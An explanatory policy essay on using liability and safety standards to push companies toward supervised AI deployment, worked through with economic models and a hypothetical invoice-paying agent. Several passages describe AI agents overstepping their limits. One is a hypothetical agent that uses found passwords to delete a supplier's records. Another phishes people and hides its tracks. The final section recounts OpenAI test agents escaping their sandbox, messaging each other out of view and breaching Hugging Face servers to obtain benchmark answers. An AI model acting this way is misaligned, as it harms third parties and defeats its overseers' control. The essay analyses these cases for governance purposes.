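# Using Liability and Safety Standards to Make Companies Deploy AI Under Supervision

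## The proposal and the legal background

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. A company that is liable for an artificial intelligence (AI) system it trains or runs must compensate the people the system injures. Some lawyers, officials and AI researchers want to use this duty to influence how companies release AI. They reason that a company will watch its systems more closely if it expects to pay for the damage. The proposal combines liability with safety standards, which are requirements written before any harm occurs. An inspector can check a system or a company against them. The intended result is supervised deployment, in which companies use an AI system within set limits and people can see what it does and stop or correct it in time.

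The argument consists of four claims, each of which depends on the one before it:

1. The law makes developers responsible for the harm their AI systems do.
2. Responsible developers want clear standards, because a standard tells them in advance how much care is enough. Their responsibility also gives courts and lawmakers a reason to set one.
3. Meeting the standards and avoiding damages costs least when people supervise the AI.
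4. Companies therefore deploy it that way.

Legislators and judges can choose to make developers responsible, but the prediction that companies will then deploy AI under supervision can turn out wrong. A statute may assign responsibility without changing how companies deploy AI, for instance because the company could never pay the damages, or because the employee who watches the AI approves everything it does.

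Lawmakers can also offer companies immunity from liability in exchange for measures such as outside audits and disclosure. ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls this immunity the "carrot" and damages the "stick". The offer works only where companies already face liability, because immunity is worth little to a company that nobody could have sued.

### Who is involved

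An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself. For example, an accounting firm might build an agent on another company's model and sell it as a service that pays businesses' invoices. The company that trained the model and decided how to release it is the developer. The accounting firm is the deployer, which some legislative bills call the "operator". A furniture maker that buys the service is the user, and its bookkeeper connects the bank account and tells the agent which invoices to pay.

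An invoice from a timber supplier does not match the order. The agent tries to settle the difference by logging in to the supplier's billing system with a password it found in an old email and deleting records there. The supplier cannot send bills for a week and loses, say, $200,000. The supplier is a third party because it neither bought nor used the agent.

If the agent had paid a forged invoice instead, the furniture maker would have borne the loss. But it could have bargained for refunds or payment limits in its contract with the accounting firm, and it can take its business elsewhere. The timber supplier had no chance to bargain with the firm, so it must rely on tort law, which deals with wrongs between people whether or not they have a contract.

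In practice, the chain of companies can be longer. *Where We Are Headed Part II*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes a startup that builds a sales agent on another company's model and sells it to a struggling business. The business's managers tell the agent to be more aggressive, and it starts making defamatory claims about competitors. The competitors have plainly been wronged, but the model's developer, the startup and the business all contributed to the harm.

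### How a claim for damages works

In an ordinary negligence claim the injured party has to establish four things: duty, breach, causation and damage.

Duty means that the defendant owed the claimant reasonable care. This is rarely in doubt when the harm is foreseeable physical injury, but it often is when the harm is lost money. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), points out that American negligence law recognizes a duty to avoid purely economic or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If a careless developer's sales agent defrauds a consumer, he writes, existing doctrine gives the consumer no negligence claim against the developer or anyone else. The timber supplier has the same difficulty. Most of its $200,000 loss is from lost business, so a court could reject its case against the developer without considering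 what the developer did.

Breach means that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. The inquiry is narrow, as Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* illustrates with a car accident. A court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to others. Similarly, a judge in the invoice case might examine whether the accounting firm skipped a customary test without asking whether an agent should have had free use of a customer's email and bank account.

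A claimant does not always need to know what went on inside the model. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) quotes the law professor Anat Lior, who gives the example of an autonomous car that runs a red light, where a court may infer fault from the event alone.

Causation means that the breach led to the harm. The supplier would have to show that the missing test would probably have caught the behavior. Damage is an actual loss that a court can measure in money. If the agent had entered the billing system and left without changing anything, the accounting firm would probably have owed nothing for the same carelessness.

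How much of this a claimant must prove depends on the liability rule.

- Negligence makes only those pay who failed to take reasonable care. According to Ramakrishnan it is the one form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today.
- Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect in its product. No American state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Even where it counts as a product, Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes, influential guidance for judges has since 1998 tested a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, which is closer to negligence than to strict liability.
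- Strict liability makes a party pay for the harm it caused even if it took all reasonable care. It traditionally covers abnormally dangerous things, such as explosives, and wild animals. Under this rule the supplier could skip the argument about testing and prove only that the agent caused its loss.

### Rules before harm and payment after it

Someone can claim damages only after a loss. Until then, the company chooses its own precautions and guesses how a court would judge them. A safety rule applies from the start, and a regulator can enforce it before anyone is harmed. For the invoice agent, such a rule might require human approval for payments above a certain sum, forbid the agent from using passwords it wasn't given, and require test results before the service opens.

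The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) cites American nuclear plants as a precedent from another industry. They may operate only if government-appointed experts approve a study that estimates the yearly risk of a meltdown at less than one in a million. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wants requirements for AI to rise with the danger: none for the weakest systems, audits for the next tier, then numerical limits on risk, and mathematical proof of controllability for the most powerful.

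Both methods have drawbacks. Regulators must know in advance what a rule should require, and for a new technology they often do not. Liability leaves that choice to the company, which knows its system best, but compensation cannot undo a death or restore a ruined business. A law can also combine the two methods. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government stop a release, and override state AI laws.

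### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Families were already suing chatbot companies over suicides in 2025. AI agents widened the problem because they act on other people's systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By that autumn, Wall Street firms, retailers and airlines were using agents, as Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*.

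Congress took up the matter within weeks. At a hearing on 30 September, the Republican senator Josh Hawley broke with the White House and much of his party by calling for new AI rules (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*). He and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). After the Democrats won both chambers in November, they began preparing bills on independent testing and company liability, which are expected to follow their takeover in January (EconoTimes, 2026, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing,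 Consumer Safeguards and Liability*).

### Liability as a bridge to regulation

Almost everyone in this debate says that AI companies should answer for the harm they do. They disagree about whether that is enough.

Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, treats liability as an interim measure until regulation is in place. Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to stop companies from building systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability. He thinks this will eventually require regulation, but regulation is slow. Industry resists it, and the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. Developers are already liable for damage they cause. Clarifying that liability for the riskiest systems "can be done immediately, without highly detailed standards being developed", and the standards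 can come later.

Aguirre would make liability strict for systems strong in all three properties. It would also be joint and several, so an injured person could collect the whole sum from any responsible party, which could then recover shares from the others. Executives and directors would be personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct. Developers of safer systems could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing why their systems qualify for it, which gives them a reason to test and keep records. Aguirre expects that companies facing this liability would hold back the most dangerous systems until they could make them controllable. He calls liability the wrong mechanism for large-scale risks to the public, for which he wants agencies comparable to those that oversee aviation and medicines.

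Aguirre's plan doesn't need finished standards, but it couldn't take effect immediately. He wants legislation to establish the strict liability, and twenty months after his essay Congress was still working on bills. He also concedes that lawsuits take years and may end in payments too small to matter to a large company, so he adds personal liability for executives. Some lawyers support acting before standards exist. LawAI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) call liability a potentially cost-effective way to reduce risk without discouraging innovation, especially under uncertainty.

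### Liability in place of new rules

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who chairs the president's council of science advisers, prefer existing liability law to new rules. Both spoke out in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down on their own. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that Sacks argued that product liability and market pressure already discipline the companies, and objected to an approval process that would supersede product liability.

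Bessent told a House committee two days later that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". He urged Congress to refuse the companies any exemption, according to *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (Bracken, 2026). Amodei had asked for a waiver covering certain safety conversations, a narrower request than Bessent made it sound when he attacked it. Sacks treated the request as an issue of antitrust law, which prohibits collusion between competitors. OpenAI, however, had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI. Bessent also held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face breach and said of the companies, "They can slow down any time they want to," in an interview quoted in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers* (Pringle, 2026).

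This position depends on existing law already covering the harm, which many lawyers doubt. The main American hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. In the same article, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that agents could do things that would be crimes for a human while nobody is liable, which looks much like the timber supplier's case.

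One can also support liability without opposing regulation. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) favors liability but objects to its use as an argument against regulation. The European Union has both. Its AI Act regulates systems by risk, and its product liability rules cover standalone software from 9 December 2026. The administration itself has not relied only on lawsuits. On 9 October its Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on AI, told companies that they must disclose incidents immediately and remedy the harm. This is a rule of conduct, although Eastland reports that the task force did not specify the consequences of breaking it.

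### Liability with regulation

Ramakrishnan defends negligence law against scholars who would replace it with something stricter, and he thinks courts can adapt it to AI. But he concludes that liability alone is inadequate and "in certain respects perverse", because it can discourage developers from looking for risks and cannot deter harms too large for them to pay for. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce the risks of their work, and to empower independent experts or officials to check, before anyone is hurt, that they do.

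In 2024, Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. He wrote that command-and-control rules might be premature while dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now says those capabilities are emerging. He disagrees with Aguirre about the liability rule, because Aguirre would impose strict liability on the most dangerous systems and Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the foundation. Unlike Bessent and Sacks, both men think a government cannot leave the largest risks to lawsuits.

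## When liability makes supervision the cheaper choice

The third claim is that a company that must pay for the harm its AI does will find it cheapest to have people supervise the AI. Economists who study accidents test such claims by adding what a company spends on precautions to the damages it can expect to pay. In *Liability for Accidents* (2005), the economist Steven Shavell writes this total as x + p(x)h, where x is the spending on precautions, p(x) is the probability of an accident given that spending, and h is the harm.

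The total cost to society is the cost of care plus the expected harm, whether or not the company pays for that harm. A company that always pays in full therefore chooses the amount of care that is best for society. It stops adding precautions once another dollar of care would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm. A company that expects to pay for only part of the harm stops earlier.

### Shavell's four conditions

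In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell identified four factors that affect the choice between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability works better than safety standards when companies know more than the state about their risks, as AI companies usually do about their own systems. A regulator who cannot tell companies apart has to set one standard for all. Shavell shows in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) that the best uniform standard suits a company of average risk, so safer companies spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little. Under liability, the accounting firm can fit its precautions to its own risk, since it knows which accounts its invoice agent can reach and how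 often the agent has made mistakes. Weil (2025) adds in *The Case for AI Liability* that lawmakers need some agreement about the size of a risk before they can write a rule, whereas damages depend on the injuries that occur.

The state may still know things that companies do not. Shavell extends his model to include a danger that is common to all companies and that only the regulator can measure. Companies that underestimate this danger take even less care than in the original model. An agency that collected incident reports from many deployers could have this kind of knowledge if it learned of a flaw in a widely used AI model before most of them encountered it.

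A company's ability to pay matters because it has no reason to worry about damages beyond its assets. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) notes that early-stage companies with limited funds provide many of today's AI legal services.

A company can avoid being sued if its victims do not know who harmed them, or if a lawsuit would cost them more than they could win. Both are likely with AI agents. The timber supplier may find its billing records gone and not know who is responsible. Weil describes an agent whose user tells it to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks, so even a careful user would not notice. Even when victims know whom to blame, the expense of proving the case can stop them from suing. This expense is often prohibitive in AI legal services, according to *Spreading the Risk of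 Scalable Legal Services*.

Liability is cheap to run when accidents are rare, because courts and lawyers have no work to do until one happens. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) makes this point about negligence and contrasts it with regulation, which requires checking companies that have harmed nobody. If 100 firms ran agents and each firm had a 4% yearly chance of a serious accident, courts would have about four accidents to consider in a typical year, but a regulator might have to inspect all 100 firms. Random inspections would reduce the regulator's costs, and some precautions are easy to check. For example, an inspector can quickly find out whether a payment system requires a second person's approval, while it is harder to prove in court what an agent did inside someone else's billing system.

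Shavell thought that existing law broadly follows these conditions, leaving most ordinary accident risks to liability and regulating activities with significant hazards to health or the environment. AI agents could cause both kinds of harm. If an agent damages one supplier's records and leaves a clear log, the harm resembles a car accident. If thousands of copies caused small losses at thousands of businesses that never learned the cause, the harm would be more like pollution, and liability would do little to prevent it.

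### The payment share

Inability to pay and the chance of not being sued affect a company's decision in the same way, by lowering its payment share, the fraction of the harm it causes that it expects to pay for. In Shavell's 1983 model, a company minimizes x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where q is the chance that a victim sues and y is the company's assets. Suppose an accident causes $50 million of harm, the company has $30 million in assets, and victims sue half the time. The company expects to pay $15 million per accident, so its payment share is 0.3.

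The rules on damages can also lower the share. Shavell's 2005 survey notes that courts sometimes exclude losses that are hard to estimate, such as the profits a store loses after a fire, and that ceilings on damages lead to too little care. Most of the timber supplier's loss is the kind courts are reluctant to compensate.

### The invoice agent in numbers

The figures in this example are illustrative. The accounting firm's agent has a 4% chance each year of causing a $50 million loss to third parties. If people approve risky payments, the chance falls to 1%. Approval costs $1 million a year. Assume that the accounting firm alone is responsible and that liability is strict. (Under negligence, a firm that took reasonable care would owe nothing.)

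Approval reduces the expected harm from $2 million a year (4% of $50 million) to $0.5 million. Society spends $1 million to prevent $1.5 million of expected harm, so it is better off by $0.5 million a year.

The firm saves only its payment share of that $1.5 million. It gains from approval if

payment share × $1.5 million > $1 million,

which means that the share must be above two thirds.

| Payment share | Firm's yearly cost without approval | Firm's yearly cost with approval | Cheaper for the firm |
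|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 million | $1.50 million | Approval |
| 0.8 | $1.60 million | $1.40 million | Approval |
| 2/3 | $1.33 million | $1.33 million | No difference |
| 0.3 | $0.60 million | $1.15 million | No approval |

If the share is 0.3, approval would save the firm $450,000 in expected damages but cost it $1 million. So the firm does not supervise, even though it is strictly liable and supervision would benefit society.

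The threshold is the cost of supervision divided by the expected harm it prevents, so cheaper supervision can have the same effect as stronger liability. If better software reduced the cost of approval to $400,000, the threshold would fall to about 0.27, and a firm with a payment share of 0.3 would supervise. But a firm that thought both accident probabilities were half their true values would expect approval to prevent only $750,000 of harm, and at the original cost it would reject approval even with a payment share of 1.

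### Multiplying damages

Courts can make up for a low chance of suit by awarding more than the harm. Shavell shows that if a company pays for a harm h with probability q, damages of (1/q)h bring its expected payment back to h. Suppose the accounting firm's share is 0.3 because it pays in only three cases out of ten. Multiplying damages by 1/0.3 raises the award from $50 million to about $167 million. The firm would then pay an average of $50 million per accident, so it again faces $2 million a year in expected liability without approval and $0.5 million with it. That $1.5 million reduction makes it worthwhile to spend $1 million on approval.

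This works only if the firm has $167 million. If it pays a 0.3 share of the harm because it owns just $15 million, a larger award changes nothing. The court also has to estimate how often companies escape liability. If it multiplied damages by 1/0.3 but victims recovered in six cases out of ten, the firm would expect to pay twice the harm. It would then be willing to spend up to $3 million a year on approvals that prevent $1.5 million of harm, or might give up a useful service.

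For this reason, even supporters of strict liability are wary of punitive damages, the usual legal term for awards that exceed the harm. In *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* (2023), the AI researcher John Wentworth argues that they generally defeat the purpose of liability because they work like a ban. He allows a possible exception for common harms that few people bring claims over, the case Shavell's formula covers.

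Weil has proposed punitive damages for a different problem, disasters so large that no company could pay for them. Courts would award these damages in smaller "near miss" cases that involve the same danger. He acknowledges in a post for LawAI that this fails if no smaller accidents happen before the disaster.

### Taking more care and doing less

Approval is a form of care, since it makes each payment less dangerous. A company can also reduce harm by doing less of the risky activity, for instance by running the agent for fewer clients. Shavell illustrated the difference with taxis in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Even careful drivers have more accidents the more they drive. If they must pay for these accidents, fares rise to cover the cost and people take fewer rides. If they don't have to pay, fares are too low, so people take too many rides and there are too many accidents.

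Suppose the accounting firm's approval costs and the harm it causes both rise in proportion to its number of clients. Approval costs $1,000 per client, and the harm that still occurs averages $500 per client. Setting aside its other costs, a firm that pays for all of this harm has to charge each client at least $1,500. A client who would gain only $1,200 from the service won't buy it, which is the right result because serving that client would cost society $1,500. If the firm had to pay for approval but not for the remaining harm, it could charge $1,000, the client would buy, and society would lose $300.

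Regulation often has the same gap. Shavell's 2005 survey gives the example of a factory that must install smoke scrubbers but may produce as much as it likes, even though some smoke gets past them. A rule requiring approval of risky payments would likewise not limit the number of agents. The gap matters more for software than for taxis because a firm can copy an agent at little cost, while each new taxi needs a car and a driver.

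### Other ways to reduce exposure

When its expected damages rise, a company will compare human approval with other ways to lower them, including withdrawing the product. Suppose the agent earns the accounting firm $1.2 million a year before safety costs and damages, and is worth another $1 million to clients beyond what they pay. Under full liability, the service costs the firm $1.5 million a year even with human approval, so the firm closes it, although its total value to society is $2.2 million. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that when an innovation is worth more to society than to the company that makes it, it may be better to set safety standards in advance and reduce liability for companies that comply, in some situations to zero.

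A company can also narrow the product. The accounting firm might take away the agent's access to email and stored passwords. Suppose this costs $200,000 a year in lost sales and cuts the chance of the big loss from 4% to 1.5%. Under full liability, the firm's yearly cost would be $950,000, compared with $1.5 million for the original agent with approval. Adding approval to the narrower agent would cost $1 million and prevent at most $750,000 of harm. The firm would therefore sell the narrower agent without supervision, and society would gain because the limits replace human approval at a lower total cost.

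When liability leads companies to narrow what they offer, the result is not always safer, because what they drop depends on which products the law treats more strictly. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) considers a rule that would hold agents built for a particular field to a higher standard of care than general-purpose agents doing the same work. Developers such as OpenAI and Google might respond by not building specialized agents, and customers might then use general-purpose agents for that work instead.

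Contracts let a company move the cost to someone else. Providers of AI legal services frequently limit their liability by contract, according to *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*. Such a term would not bind the timber supplier, but the accounting firm could require the furniture maker to reimburse it for any damages it has to pay. Makers of aircraft autopilots have also mostly avoided liability, at first through careful disclaimers and warnings and by fighting claims instead of settling them, according to Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) in *Liability for robots I*. Airlines pay for autopilot accidents, and pilots have a duty to monitor the system and override it when it becomes unsafe.

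Moving the cost reduces harm only if the party that bears it can reduce the risk. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) similarly finds, in a theoretical model of AI systems that produce false output, that making the operator liable instead of the developer can be desirable only if it leads the operator to monitor the system. The furniture maker's bookkeeper, who sees a list of paid invoices at the end of the week, could not have stopped the agent from logging in to the supplier's system.

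A firm may save the most by hiding harm. Under full liability, its cheapest option with the original agent is approval, which costs $1.5 million a year. If it could lower its payment share from 1 to 0.3 by keeping few logs and settling complaints quietly, it could run the agent unsupervised for $600,000 a year. It would gain as long as concealment cost less than $900,000 a year. Shavell recommends punitive damages for those who conceal harm, such as a firm that dumps toxic waste at night. But larger awards also make successful concealment more valuable, so they need to come with duties to keep records and report incidents.

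Some precautions reduce lawsuits without reducing harm. Wentworth gives the example of doctors who order unnecessary tests to protect themselves against malpractice claims, while hospitals remain unreliable about hand washing. The equivalent for the invoice agent would be an approval screen on which a clerk accepts every payment. Wentworth proposes making the hospital liable for harm regardless of the precautions it took. Under such a rule, a firm gains nothing from having a clerk who never rejects a payment.

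### The objection that liability does not favor supervision

The narrower agent illustrates a weakness in the third claim. A company that pays for all the harm it does will choose the deployment with the lowest combined cost of damages and precautions. It will therefore have people supervise the AI only where supervision reduces damages by more than it costs.

Suppose approval reduced the yearly chance of the loss from 4% to 3% instead of to 1%. Approval would then cost $1 million and prevent $0.5 million of expected harm, so a firm that had to pay for all the harm it caused would skip approval, pay for any harm, and continue operating. Wentworth considers this a merit of liability and compares it to a railroad whose steam engines sometimes set crops on fire. If the trains are worth more than the crops, the railroad compensates the farmers and keeps running.

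Liability can even discourage supervision if human approval makes a loss more likely. People may approve a forged invoice that the agent had flagged, or take a day to confirm a suspicious transfer that the agent would have blocked within seconds. If human approval raised the chance of the loss from 4% to 5%, it would cost a firm with a payment share of 0.3 an extra $1.15 million a year in wages and damages. At a share of 1 it would cost an extra $1.5 million, so a firm that has to pay for more of the harm has a stronger reason to remove the people.

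Guerra and colleagues think this situation will be common. Writing about robots such as self-driving cars, they argue that machine error will probably harm society far less than human negligence, and that operators would often be unwise to override a machine whose decisions they cannot follow. They would welcome the shift to robots even if the law could not make robots safer. How well human reviewers perform is an empirical question, and the answer will differ between tasks.

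The cheaper choice can also change as AI improves. Suppose a later version of the invoice agent had a 0.8% chance of causing the loss on its own and a 0.2% chance with human approval. Reviewers would then cost $1 million and prevent only $300,000 of expected harm, so the firm would dismiss them, even though the same law had led it to hire them. De Chiara and colleagues find that the best assignment of liability may also vary as the technology develops.

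Someone who wants only to minimize the total cost of accidents and precautions can accept that a company won't employ reviewers who help too little to justify their wages. The objection is more serious for people who value supervision for reasons that damages don't capture. A person watching an agent may notice a dangerous tendency before it hurts anyone. Other companies that use the same model would benefit from knowing about it, but the accounting firm earns nothing from that benefit. The firm also won't pay reviewers to guard against a catastrophe whose damages would exceed what it could pay.

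### Requiring supervision directly

Lawmakers who want supervised deployment for these reasons can require it. A safety standard might require any business whose agent sends payments to have a person approve the risky ones. The accounting firm would then have to spend the $1 million or stop offering the service, whatever its payment share.

The standard still needs a penalty, because a firm with a share of 0.3 saves $550,000 a year by ignoring it. If inspectors visited one firm in four each year, the fine would have to exceed $2.2 million. A fine of that size is far smaller than the damages for an accident, so more firms could pay it, and the regulator could collect it before anyone suffered a loss.

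Liability remains useful alongside the standard. In Shavell's 1983 model, companies must meet the standard before they may operate, and they also owe damages for any harm. Companies that pose low risks do only what the standard requires, while those that pose higher risks may do more. For example, a firm whose agent could cause a $300 million loss might spend another $1 million on a second approver if this cut the chance of that loss from 1% to 0.5%, because it would save up to $1.5 million in expected damages. Regulators can then set a lower standard than they would need without liability. Shavell finds this combination best when companies pay for a substantial part of the harm but not all of it. If they pay for very little, liability adds nothing to the standard, and if they always pay in full, the standard is unnecessary.

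Accepting this reply means giving up part of the original argument. Companies would supervise because a rule required it, and regulators would have to show that supervision is worth its cost. They could get this wrong. If approval cut an agent's chance of causing the $50 million loss from 1% to 0.25%, the firm would have to spend $1 million to prevent $375,000 of expected harm. Where reviewers make results worse, mandatory approval would cause accidents that the firm would have avoided under liability alone. Regulators can limit these mistakes by applying the requirement only to large payments or agents with broad access, and by dropping it for uses where tests show that human review does not help.

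## Deciding which company is responsible

In the example so far, only the accounting firm paid for the harm its invoice agent did. But several companies contributed to the timber supplier's loss, and a liability law has to specify which of them is responsible. Economists usually recommend holding responsible the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. That party must also know about the danger and be able to act on it.

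### The companies behind the invoice agent

Axios points out that responsibility for an agent can fall on the model's maker, a cloud provider, the company that customized the agent, and the user who gave it a task. The invoice agent involves all four parties.

The developer can train its model not to use passwords that nobody gave it, which protects potential victims of every agent built on that model. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, treats the developer as the party best placed to prevent harm. Its findings state that only the developer has access to the training data, test results and control mechanisms that determine whether a model is reasonably safe.

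The cloud host rents out the computers the model runs on. It could cut off an agent that bombards another company with login attempts. But it usually doesn't know what an agent is supposed to be doing, and its customers would not want it to read documents such as their invoices to find out.

The accounting firm decides which accounts the agent can reach and whether a person approves risky actions. The developer can't make these choices for every business that uses its model.

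The furniture maker could have given the agent a new mailbox with no old passwords in it. This may be the cheapest precaution, but the bookkeeper would have thought of it only if someone had warned her. The model bill therefore lets a court find an AI model defective if the developer or another company in the chain failed to give adequate warnings.

Even the timber supplier could have helped by requiring a second login code. Courts often reduce damages when the victim was careless too.

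Sometimes one company has several of these roles. ARI mentions that OpenAI's experimental agent Operator reportedly spent a user's money without authorization. OpenAI both trained the model and offered the agent, so there was no separate deployer to share the blame.

### When two companies should take precautions

Often more than one company should be responsible. Suppose 100 accounting firms run agents on the same model. As before, each firm has a 4% yearly chance of a $50 million loss, and can cut that chance by three quarters by paying $1 million a year for human approval. The developer can also train the model to leave other people's passwords alone, which cuts every firm's chance of a loss by a quarter and costs $5 million a year, or $50,000 per firm.

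| Who takes precautions | Yearly cost of precautions per firm | Expected harm per firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $2.000 million | $2.000 million |
| Developer only | $0.050 million | $1.500 million | $1.550 million |
| Accounting firm only | $1.000 million | $0.500 million | $1.500 million |
| Both | $1.050 million | $0.375 million | $1.425 million |

The total is lowest when both the developer and the accounting firms act. If the law made only the firms pay, they would introduce approval, but the developer would have no reason to improve the model. The improvement would save the firms $12.5 million a year together, so they could offer to pay for it, but each would prefer that the others paid. If the law made only the developer pay, it would improve the model, but it would also have to make 100 firms employ reviewers and check that they did.

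Splitting every loss in half doesn't solve the problem. Once the developer had improved the model, approval would prevent $1.125 million of expected harm per firm, but a firm that paid for half of the harm would save only $562,500, so it would not spend $1 million on reviewers. The total would be $1.55 million per firm, which is worse than if the accounting firms alone were liable.

The split works better if it depends on what each company did. Suppose a court makes the accounting firm pay the whole loss if the firm skipped approval, and makes the developer pay it if the developer skipped the training. A firm would then expect to pay $1.5 million a year without reviewers and at most $1.375 million with them. A developer would expect to pay $50 million across the 100 firms if it skipped the training and at most $42.5 million if it improved the model. Both would take their precautions, provided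 that courts could find out whether each company had done so.

### Joint and several liability in practice

A third party rarely knows how much each company contributed to its loss. Joint and several liability lets it collect the full amount from any liable company, and the companies settle their shares afterwards. If a court assigned 60% of the timber supplier's $200,000 loss to the accounting firm and 40% to the developer, the supplier could still demand all $200,000 from the developer. The developer would then bring a contribution claim against the accounting firm for $120,000. If the firm had gone out of business, the developer would bear that $120,000 loss. Without joint liability, the supplier would receive only $80,000.

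Developers have a reason to be careful about whom they supply if they may have to pay damages that an insolvent customer owes. A developer might refuse to let an agent send payments unless the deployer has reviewers and insurance. But victims will tend to sue the richest company even if its part was small, and a developer that fears this may turn away startups that would have used its model safely.

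The Future of Life Institute's bill limits this risk. Joint liability applies only if the model is defective, and only to companies whose actions or failures to act were a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to assign responsibility. When courts divide the loss, they must consider how much each company contributed to the harm and to the defect, what it knew about the model's risks, and how close its actions were to the harm. A careless accounting firm that used a model that was not defective would face an ordinary negligence claim instead.

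Under the bill's broad definitions, anyone who uses a model, even for their own purposes, is a "deployer", including the furniture maker. A cloud host that makes the model available to customers is a "distributor". The supplier could therefore try to recover the full $200,000 from either company, although the furniture maker could argue that connecting a mailbox was not a proximate cause. Legislators who want to protect ordinary customers would have to exempt them or cap their share. The bill also doesn't define "harm", so existing state law would probably decide whether the supplier can recover for lost business.

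### Contracts and altered models

Contracts can undo the law's allocation of liability. For example, if the accounting firm has agreed to reimburse the developer for any damages, the developer pays the supplier and then recovers the money from the firm. The institute's bill voids such clauses when they protect a frontier developer, roughly one that builds general models capable of serious harm. It also voids terms of service that waive or limit claims under the act. The AI LEAD Act, a bill published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, similarly targets unconscionable limits on liability.

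The ban on reimbursement protects companies from having to reimburse the developer, but not from having to reimburse each other, so the accounting firm could apparently still pass its damages on to the furniture maker. The ban also blocks some sensible agreements. For example, the developer might reasonably want a contractual right to full repayment if the firm promised to keep reviewers and then dismissed them. Under the bill, the developer could claim only the share of the damages that a court thought the firm had caused.

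Under the bill, someone who substantially alters a model replaces the developer as its manufacturer for any harm the alteration causes. To shift responsibility this way, the developer must prove that the alteration materially changed the model's behavior or risks in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that this change proximately caused the harm.

Few customers will meet this test. The accounting firm would not normally meet it by training the model further on old invoices, writing instructions for it or connecting it to a database. Nearly every deployer customizes a model in some way, so if changes like these counted, developers could almost always use them to escape liability. The accounting firm would still be liable as a deployer for harm it helped to cause.

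### The Hugging Face breach

The supply chain is of little help in deciding who is responsible when a model harms outsiders before it has any customers. This happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the harm came mainly from a research model that the company had never meant to release. It ran with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products.

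OpenAI had placed the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. But the sandboxes could reach Artifactory, a service for installing software packages. During training in May, agents began leaving each other messages there, and on 26 May one agent used the service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed this kind of activity within days. A monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

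Heavy use by the agents crashed Artifactory on 4 July. Security staff rebuilt it, which also erased the messages. The leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board. OpenAI then restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had a new board.

In the test, called ExploitGym, agents must break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and agents that were stuck started looking for solutions on other companies' systems. On 10 July, one agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Over the next few days, agents used these together with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run code on dozens of its servers and obtain some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July,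 and the company announced its involvement two days later.

News reports have given different numbers of agents. Greenblatt (2026), who investigated the incident with colleagues at Redwood Research and METR, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board between 7 and 13 July, of which 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI was both developer and deployer, and it could have prevented the breach most easily, either by disconnecting Artifactory from the internet or by keeping the tests paused until it understood what the agents had been doing. Hugging Face and the users who exposed their credentials could have had better security, but they had no way of knowing about the tests.

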